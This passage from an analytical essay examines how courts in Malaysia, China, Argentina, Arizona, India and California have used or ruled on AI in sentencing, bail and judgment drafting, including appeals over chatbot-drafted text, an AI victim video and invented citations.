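| Period | Planned coverage |
|---|---|
| From 23 July 2021 | 20 offences in Kuala Lumpur and Shah Alam, including assault, theft, drug possession and traffic offences |
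| August to December 2021 | 30 offences |
| January to April 2022 | Other offences recorded in the courts' electronic system |

The Malaysian Bar complained that it had not seen the guidelines and that criminal lawyers had had no chance to comment on them.

The software's recommendations for peninsular Malaysia were based on past cases in Sabah and Sarawak, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026). Those cases are a doubtful basis for sentencing someone in Kuala Lumpur if magistrates in Sabah were severe because drug cases were so common there. OxRec's developers had a similar problem when they used a Swedish formula for predicting reoffending in the Netherlands, but they could adjust it to the Dutch reoffending rate. Kuala Lumpur's courts could adjust the recommendations only to their own past sentences, which might be no better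 as a guide.

Reports conflict on what happened next. In April 2022, when the last phase was due to end, a spokesperson for the Chief Justice told Chandran that the use of AI in courts was "still in the trial stage". Two months later, The Star's *Justice backed by AI* (2022) reported that use in the peninsula was still only planned. But at least one Kuala Lumpur magistrate had already used the program, in Adrian Kheung's case, so The Star may have meant that the judiciary had not approved it permanently.

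By July 2026 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice listed Malaysia's AI tools for criminal justice as nationwide. Judges had no compulsory training in AI, and no rules dealt specifically with AI in criminal proceedings. The government expected to introduce an AI governance bill later in the year, but its published plans did not mention criminal procedure.

Courts in Sabah continued to use the program. In 2025 the High Court in Sandakan heard an appeal from Sukerdi bin Damit, who argued that his sentence for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine was excessive. A magistrate had given him the ten months that the program recommended. The High Court upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. It reviewed the magistrate's reasoning in the ordinary way and did not test the program, much as American appeal courts have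 done with risk scores.

### How much the recommendation influences judges

Judges followed the recommendation in a third of the pilot cases that the Khazanah Research Institute analysed. Some imposed lighter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others imposed harsher ones because they thought the recommended sentence would not deter people.

This is evidence that judges do not follow the program automatically, but it does not measure how much the program influences them. If a magistrate would have imposed 18 months but imposes 12 after seeing a recommendation of 10, the program has affected the sentence even though the magistrate did not follow it. As with Virginia's score, some of the judges who followed the recommendation would probably have chosen the same sentence anyway.

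Hamid, the defence lawyer, worries most about inexperienced magistrates. He told Chandran that "the AI acts like a senior judge" and that young magistrates may accept its answer without question. He also said many lawyers would not challenge the result.

### Consistency and individual sentences

Abang Iskandar told Liew that Malaysian judges had given different sentences for similar offences, and that reading the past cases submitted by lawyers could take an hour or more, while the program took a few minutes. A defendant's time in prison should not depend on which magistrate is sitting that day. Denis's lawyer used the constitutional guarantee of equality against the program, but the guarantee can also support this argument for consistency.

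Judges can differ widely, as Manchanda and colleagues found among bail magistrates in Harris County. A recommendation shown in open court can also help the defence, because the lawyer can ask why a magistrate has gone well above it. Purshotaman Puvanendran, a criminal lawyer, welcomed the program because prosecutors already tell courts about sentencing trends, and the software only makes this quicker. However, a defence lawyer can read the cases a prosecutor cites and point out how they differ from the client's, which is impossible when the software gives only a number.

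The argument for individual sentencing is that the form leaves out facts that may matter to the sentence. Suppose two men of the same age, with the same job and record, are each caught with 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, but one has since entered treatment and stayed off drugs for four months. The program would recommend the same sentence for both, although many judges would want to treat them differently. Abang Iskandar accepts that the program may miss what is unique to a case, and gives this as a reason for leaving judges free to depart from its recommendation.

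Charles Hector Fernandez, a human rights lawyer, adds that sentences change with the times and public opinion. A program built on cases from 2014 to 2019 will keep recommending sentences as severe as those given in that period until somebody updates it.

Malaysian law partly supports this side. The criminal lawyer Daniel Annamalai told Mohanakrishnan that courts must sentence "according to law". A 1981 decision interpreted this to mean that a punishment must fall within the statutory limits and follow judicial principles, including those on aggravating and mitigating factors. A magistrate who adopted the program's figure without considering those factors would therefore make a legal error, though the defence would have to prove it.

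Both sides would agree that similar cases deserve similar sentences, but they disagree about which facts make two cases similar. The program compares cases using only about half a dozen entries on a form. That may be enough for a routine traffic fine, but it seems far too little for rape, one of the first two offences the courts chose for the program, because the violence used and the harm to the victim vary enormously.

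Courts can also pursue consistency without copying past sentences. Sabah and Sarawak have a calculator for wildlife crimes, WILDCAL, which applies written sentencing guidelines. According to Newswav's *Mobile court for kids a milestone*, the judiciary credits the guidelines with making fines and penalties more consistent, but gives no figures. Lawyers can read the guidelines and argue that they are too harsh. The courts planned to review them with WWF-Malaysia in 2026. They also intend to add AI to the calculator after collecting data until the end of 2026.

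### Deviation alerts in China

In China, the pressure to conform can come from a senior judge. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on the use of AI in the courts say that AI may not replace a judge's decision, however advanced the technology, and that judges may choose whether to use its help. The opinions also encourage software that finds similar past cases and helps draft judgments, in order to make decisions more uniform. Under the heading of court management, they encourage warnings about judgments that deviate from the usual pattern.

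These warnings are harder for judges to ignore than the Malaysian recommendation because they also go to a division head or court president. The 2022 opinions allow AI results to be used as a reference in supervising trials as well as in deciding them, so a judge's right to refuse the software's help offers little protection against such warnings.

Suppose the software calculates an expected sentence of ten months and sends an alert if the judge departs from it by more than 30%. The judge thinks six months is right, but that would trigger an alert, and the judge would have to explain the sentence to a superior who may influence promotions. The judge therefore imposes seven months, which triggers no alert. Nobody ordered the longer sentence and the judge formally decided the case, but the defendant serves an extra month. An appeal court would see an ordinary sentence and no alert in the file.

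Albright argues that recommendations in Kentucky made it safer for judges to agree with the legislature, because they were less exposed to blame. Blame also matters in Malaysia, where an alert makes it riskier for a judge to disagree with the software, even if the judge is certain that the case is unusual.

Alerts can still help a supervisor notice a sentence far outside the normal range, which may result from a misread statute, a typing error or a bribe, before the defendant has spent months in prison. Appeal courts also press judges towards consistency, but they usually hear from both sides and publish their reasons, safeguards that a private question from a division head lacks. Showing the alert only to the judge would remove much of the pressure and still catch honest mistakes, but it would not help against bribery.

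## Decisions set aside over generative AI: Argentina, Arizona and India

The Malaysian program displays its recommendation in open court before the magistrate passes sentence. By contrast, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, used a chatbot for a judgment, and nobody else knew until an appeal court found a leftover line of the chatbot's output in the text.

### The leftover line in Esquel

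In June 2025, a trial judge in Argentina convicted a man of simple robbery for entering a flat through a broken window and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. Simple robbery in Argentina includes theft by force against property. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257* names the judge as Carlos Rogelio Richeri.

Much of the case depended on footage from security cameras near the flat. A police officer had watched the footage and recognised the defendant, and a forensic expert had compared images from it with photographs of the defendant, his clothes and his car. The defence objected that it had never been able to check the formal records of how police copied the footage. It also objected that the expert's report was dated 8 January, although the notice of the examination gave 3 January. The court rejected both objections in Part IV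 of its written judgment.

The defence appealed against the assessment of the evidence and the sentence, and did not mention AI. The judges of the local criminal appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, were reading Part IV to see how Richeri had answered the objections when they noticed the line above its heading, which read, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". On 15 October 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, they annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial before another judge.

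In the leading opinion, Judge Carina Estefanía compared Richeri's conduct with the *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025), which Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, had approved two months before the conviction. The directives let judges use generative AI as an aid but require them to check its output and protect personal data, and forbid them to delegate decisions to it. Estefanía found that Richeri could not have checked the text properly, since he had signed it with the chatbot's line still in it. Part IV also named trial participants, which suggested that he had given their names to the chatbot. He had left no record of using it. She thought he had probably delegated part of the decision itself, which the code of criminal procedure forbids.

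The passages Estefanía quoted from the directives do not expressly require judges to disclose their use of AI. She derived that duty from the principles of transparency and supervision and, more convincingly, from the needs of an appeal. The parties and the appeal court could not follow how Richeri reached his conclusion without knowing what he had asked the chatbot to do.

The evidence that Richeri had been careless was stronger than the evidence that he had delegated the decision. He had announced the conviction orally at the end of the trial, mentioning that he had considered the two objections, and supplied the written reasons later. The word "re-edited" also suggests that the chatbot was revising an existing draft. But the same line could have appeared whether he had already made up his mind and wanted only better prose or had asked the chatbot how to answer the objections.

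Part IV also wrongly stated that the footage had been played at the trial, an error Judge Martín Zacchino pointed out on appeal. An appeal court can find a mistake like this by comparing the judgment with the trial record, whether a judge, a clerk or a chatbot wrote the passage.

### Why Chubut's highest court reversed the annulment

Prosecutors challenged the annulment, and the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut reversed it in March 2026 (*Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*). Under the province's code, a court may annul a judgment only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Judges must follow the directives as part of their official duties, but a breach alone is not a ground for annulment. If an appeal court cannot reconstruct how a judge wrote a judgment, that does not prove that software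 replaced the judge's own reasoning.

The tribunal also rejected Estefanía's duty to disclose. It held that a judge's deliberation is secret, so the judge does not have to account for the materials and tools used in it. The appeal court's job is to check whether the published reasons are logical, sufficient and consistent.

This has merit because judges have always had help with their judgments, and appeal courts do not ask which paragraphs a clerk drafted. A rule that annulled every judgment with traces of a chatbot would catch a judge who forgot to delete a line but miss one who had the chatbot write everything and then removed the traces. Estefanía acknowledged that nobody would have discovered Richeri's use of the chatbot without the leftover line.

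But the tribunal also insisted that human control must be real, critical and complete before the judge issues the ruling. If deliberation is secret and judges don't have to record which tools they used, a defendant has almost no way of finding out whether the judge exercised that control.

The tribunal sent the case back to the appeal court, where new judges must rule on the arguments about evidence and sentence that the first panel had not decided. They must follow the tribunal's view that the use of AI does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The first panel had referred Richeri's conduct to the tribunal, which opened an ethics investigation, according to the AI Incident Database. The March ruling imposed no penalty on him.

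In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compares Argentina's Esquel annulment with a 2024 ruling in which Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted judges' use of generative AI under certain conditions. Both courts based their limits on the right to a "natural judge", a judge whom the law appointed in advance for such cases. A chatbot cannot be a natural judge, but this principle does not determine how much help a natural judge may accept.

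A later Colombian case was easier to decide. During a trial for sexual offences against a child, the defence found a draft conviction in the court's digital file, complete with an assessment of the evidence and an 18-year sentence. El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* reports that Colombia's Supreme Court upheld the defendant's right to due process and an impartial trial. The draft showed signs of AI, but a conviction written before the closing arguments would have been just as objectionable if the judge had written it without AI. A defence lawyer who suspects that a chatbot decided a case will usually do better to look for a defect of this kind than to try to prove who wrote the text.

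### A dead man's statement in Arizona

The AI material in the Arizona case came from the victim's family. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in 2021. A first jury found him guilty, but the court vacated the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court in words she had written.

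The video was a victim impact statement, describing the harm a crime has done to the victim or the family. It was not meant to help the judge predict anything or choose a sentence. The case is useful for challenges to risk scores because the appeal court had to decide whether unreliable material had influenced a sentence and what counted as proof.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) describes the hearing and the later appeal. The figure in the video first said it was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI, but it also called the video "a true representation" of who he was. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness. Pelkey had never said any of these words himself. Judge Todd Lang responded, "I loved that AI," and said the forgiveness felt genuine and matched what he had heard about Pelkey's character. He added that he had not heard "him" ask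 for the maximum sentence.

Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the longest term available because prosecutors had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven, and Lang acknowledged that he was exceeding the prosecution's request. But Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* reported that Horcasitas would serve less time than the state had requested. Both accounts can be true because Horcasitas had also pleaded guilty to endangerment, for which he got a little over two years. Prosecutors wanted him to serve the two terms consecutively, for a total of more than 11 years, but Lang let them run concurrently.

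Maura Grossman, who studies the use of AI in court cases, told NPR in 2025 that she saw no major legal problem with the video, partly because a judge and not a jury had watched it (WBHM, *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him*). Courts often assume that judges can disregard material that might mislead a jury, but Lang's remarks made that hard to assume in this case.

### How the Arizona court found that the video mattered

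On 30 September 2026, in *State v. Horcasitas*, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but vacated the sentence. Horcasitas's lawyers had not objected to the video at the hearing, so the court reviewed it only for fundamental error, Arizona's counterpart to plain error. Under that standard, the defendant generally must prove that the error was fundamental and caused prejudice.

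The court first considered whether the video was reliable. The state argued that it was, because Wales had been close to her brother, believed he would have said what the video said, and had kept to the sentiments in something he wrote, which another relative read out at the hearing. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family also argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencing.

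The judges disagreed because the video presented her beliefs in the victim's own voice. They compared it with photographs from an earlier murder case, which showed a police officer's children at his grave. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the Arizona Supreme Court had thought those photographs came close to being unfairly prejudicial. But they at least showed something that had happened. The judges wrote that the AI figure's opening explanation did not help because "no disclaimer could cure that error". The video could still include real footage of Pelkey.

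This seems right, although the difference is smaller than it sounds. Wales may read the same words herself at the new hearing, and she told Gault that she was prepared to. A judge hearing them from her will know they are a grieving sister's opinion of what her brother would have wanted. The video obscured this, and Lang's remarks suggest he lost sight of it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on written warnings to keep judges from giving COMPAS scores too much weight, while the Arizona court thought a warning could not work for this material.

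Lang's own praise for the video was the evidence that he had relied on it. Wales objected that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video only once, but Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. The judges could not tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but held that "there is no question it played a role".

It is harder to say how the video harmed Horcasitas. Lang gave him a year and a half more for the manslaughter than prosecutors wanted, though a forgiving victim might be expected to reduce the sentence, especially as the family had asked for the maximum, according to News-Press NOW. Perhaps the video made Pelkey's death seem an even greater loss, or perhaps the friends and relatives who spoke before it had more effect. The video may even have helped Horcasitas by persuading Lang to let the two terms run concurrently.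 Without choosing between these explanations, the judges held that considering the video had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) summarises this as a finding of both reliance and prejudice.

A strict harmless-error test would have required more than a finding that the video played some role to set aside the sentence. The Arizona court's approach was closer to *Townsend v. Burke*, where the U.S. Supreme Court declined to assume that facts the judge emphasised had made no difference. By contrast, Wisconsin's court accepted the later statement by Eric Loomis's judge that the sentence would have been the same without the COMPAS scores. A similar statement from Lang might have made the Arizona appeal much harder to win.

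The failure to object also mattered less than in Iowa, where Montez Guise's record contained nothing about how his risk tool worked, so the appeal court could not judge whether it was fit to use. In Arizona, the record gave the court everything it needed, including a video openly identified as artificial and the judge's explanation of what he thought of it. A lawyer who wants to use *Horcasitas* against a risk score will need a similar record, which in practice means requesting the completed form before sentencing and asking the judge how much weight it carried.

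Lang is due to conduct the new hearing himself, though he has already seen the video. If he imposes 10.5 years again and gives reasons that don't mention the video, Horcasitas will find it very hard to show that it still influenced him. As of early October, the court had not set a date. The state could ask the Arizona Supreme Court to review the ruling, but news outlets had not reported such a request.

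### A disclosed question in Punjab and Haryana

In March 2023, two years before the Esquel conviction, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the High Court of Punjab and Haryana in India considered a bail application from Jaswinder Singh, whom the police accused of taking part in a fatal assault. Chitkara concluded that the alleged cruelty of the attack counted against bail. He then asked ChatGPT about the law on bail "when the assailants assaulted with cruelty", to get a sense of the position worldwide, and included the question and answer in his order.

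The answer stated in general terms that courts may treat people accused of cruel violence as dangerous and be less willing to release them, but that bail depends on the circumstances and everyone is presumed innocent. Chitkara refused bail. He added that the reference to ChatGPT was not an opinion on the merits of the case and that the trial court should ignore it.

Because Chitkara disclosed the exchange, anyone can see its weaknesses. The question was worded as if the cruelty were established, although Singh had not been convicted of anything. The answer gave no sources, so it was a poor guide to the law in India or anywhere else. A lawyer could have raised both points on appeal and argued about whether the answer had affected the decision. But Chitkara disclosed the exchange only in his order, so the defence could not respond before he decided. The Malaysian magistrate who asked both lawyers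 to comment on the software's recommendation gave the defence a better opportunity to respond.

### Invented cases and the Indian rule

In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India & Anr* (2026), the Supreme Court of India dealt with a decision that, unlike Chitkara's order, rested on invented cases, though it involved neither a judge nor a criminal sentence. A customs official in Surat had fined Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The High Court of Gujarat dismissed his appeal in January 2026. Before the Supreme Court, Gadiya's lawyers argued that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles the official had cited.

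The two Supreme Court judges checked the citations themselves. Some of the cases did not exist or had false references, and some real cases did not support the points the official had cited them for. On 2 September 2026 the judges set aside both the penalty and the High Court's order, without considering whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. A different official of the same rank must now decide the matter again, and could impose the same penalty. The judges left any disciplinary action to the first official's superiors.

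The court in *Gadiya* applied a rule from another 2026 case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu & Kashmir Bank Ltd.* Under that rule, if a judge relies on material invented by AI as precedent, the result is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected it. Even an "iota" of such material is enough. The rule does not restrict the proper use of AI, and its language covers both judges and the lawyers who appear before them. *Gadiya* extends it to an official who imposes penalties, but the government's lawyer did not contest the point, so the case is not a strong test of the rule's reach.

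Harmless error works the other way, as three invented bail decisions show:

| The judge refuses bail and | Under harmless error | Under the Indian rule |
|---|---|---|
| cites an invented case for a principle that many real cases support | The decision stands | The decision is set aside |
| copies a chatbot's assessment of the evidence, with no citations | The decision probably stands if the reasons are adequate | The rule does not apply |
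| relies on another man's conviction | The decision is set aside unless the result would have been the same | The rule does not apply |

In the first case, the Indian rule requires a new hearing that will probably end the same way. This wastes court time, particularly where delays are already long, and it can also hurt defendants. If a judge grants bail for good reasons but also cites an invented case, the prosecution can use the rule to have the decision set aside.

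There are still reasons for such a strict rule. An appeal court that asks whether an invented case mattered has to guess how the judge would have reasoned without it, and the same kind of guess made Loomis's appeal unsatisfactory. Someone who didn't check whether a case exists may not have checked other things either. The rule also gives judges and officials a strong incentive to look up their citations, which usually takes only a few minutes.

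The rule is practical because a citation can be checked, but it covers only the mistakes that are easiest to find. In Esquel, the chatbot's line described the passage as "without citations", so the passage would have contained no invented precedent to look for.

### How hidden use defeats an appeal

One judge might decide to reject a defence objection and then ask a chatbot to write up the reasons. Another might ask the chatbot whether the objection has merit without having thought about it. If both receive the same paragraph and copy it into their judgments, only the second has let software decide the point. An appeal court that sees only the paragraph cannot tell which happened, and the Chubut ruling gives it no reason to find out.

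A judge who overlooked an argument tends to say nothing about it, or something vague, and that can be a ground for an appeal court to send the case back, as with C.W.'s release in New Jersey. A chatbot can write a fluent answer to an argument the judge never considered. The better that answer is written, the less often an appeal court will notice that the judge overlooked the argument.

A defence lawyer who does not know that the judge consulted a chatbot also cannot object in time. The lawyer cannot ask to see the question and answer, point out that the question was loaded, or correct a fact that the judge typed in wrongly. Guise's lawyer in Iowa could at least see that the presentence report contained a risk score. The problem is also worse than in *Gardner v. Florida*, where the defence knew that a presentence report existed.

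The comparison between chatbots and clerks is only partly apt. A judge normally knows how reliable a clerk is and can ask why the clerk reached a conclusion. The clerk also works for the court and owes it confidentiality. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, and a company outside the court may hold any witness names the judge enters. If the judge does not save the exchange, it may be impossible to reproduce later.

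Delegating a decision to a language model changes the outcome only if the model would decide differently from the judge. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in *Judge AI* (2025), using an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an invented appeal in a war crimes case. They gave the same materials to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

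The portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but the precedent did not, whereas GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the portrait. The researchers tried different instructions, but none made it decide more like the judges. GPT-4o is out of date, as is the language model that did worse than the judge in Dane County, and current models may behave differently. The GPT-4o experiment concerned an appeal against conviction, so it is only indirect evidence about bail or sentencing.

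A model unaffected by sympathy would have advantages. For instance, the video of Christopher Pelkey might not have influenced its output. But the law often allows a judge to consider remorse, hardship or a difficult childhood at sentencing, and a model that gives these little weight could produce harsher sentences without breaking any rule. If the judge signs the model's text without disclosing its source, the defendant will think a person considered those facts and decided that they did not matter.

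### What judges should have to disclose

Requiring judges to disclose every use of AI would probably achieve little. If every judgment included the same statement about software assistance, lawyers would soon stop reading the statement. And if parties could demand every draft, appeals would turn into arguments about how the judge works, which is what the Chubut tribunal wanted to prevent.

A better test is whether a reader can check the result without knowing how the judge reached it. Lawyers can look up a precedent that a judge found with AI and argue that it does not apply. But they cannot check the ruling in a comparable way if the judge used AI to decide whether a witness is believable or a defendant is too dangerous to release. Disclosure matters most in these cases, and should preferably come before the judge decides. The court could also keep the questions and answers under seal, so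 that an appeal court could read them if a party had a specific reason for suspicion. That would have resolved most of the uncertainty about Richeri with little loss of secrecy in deliberation.

The High Court of Kerala, also in India, came close to this in its 2025 policy for the state's district courts. The policy forbids judges to use AI to reach findings or decide cases, and requires courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person checked the result. The Supreme Court of India's national rules, the Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026, were still a draft open for comment when it decided *Gadiya*. The judges accepted that AI could speed up decisions as an assistive tool, but warned against letting it take the "pilot's seat".

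California's disclosure rules are weakest when judges decide cases, which is when a defendant would most need them. Under a rule the state's Judicial Council adopted in 2025, courts that allow generative AI must have a policy that requires disclosure when material for the public consists entirely of AI output. But the policy has to apply to judges only for tasks other than deciding cases. When judges decide cases, a separate standard advises them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI and leaves the choice to them. Some California judges have tried an AI assistant without notifying the parties. A defendant in such a case could challenge the judge's reasons in the ordinary way, but would have no reason to ask what the assistant had contributed.
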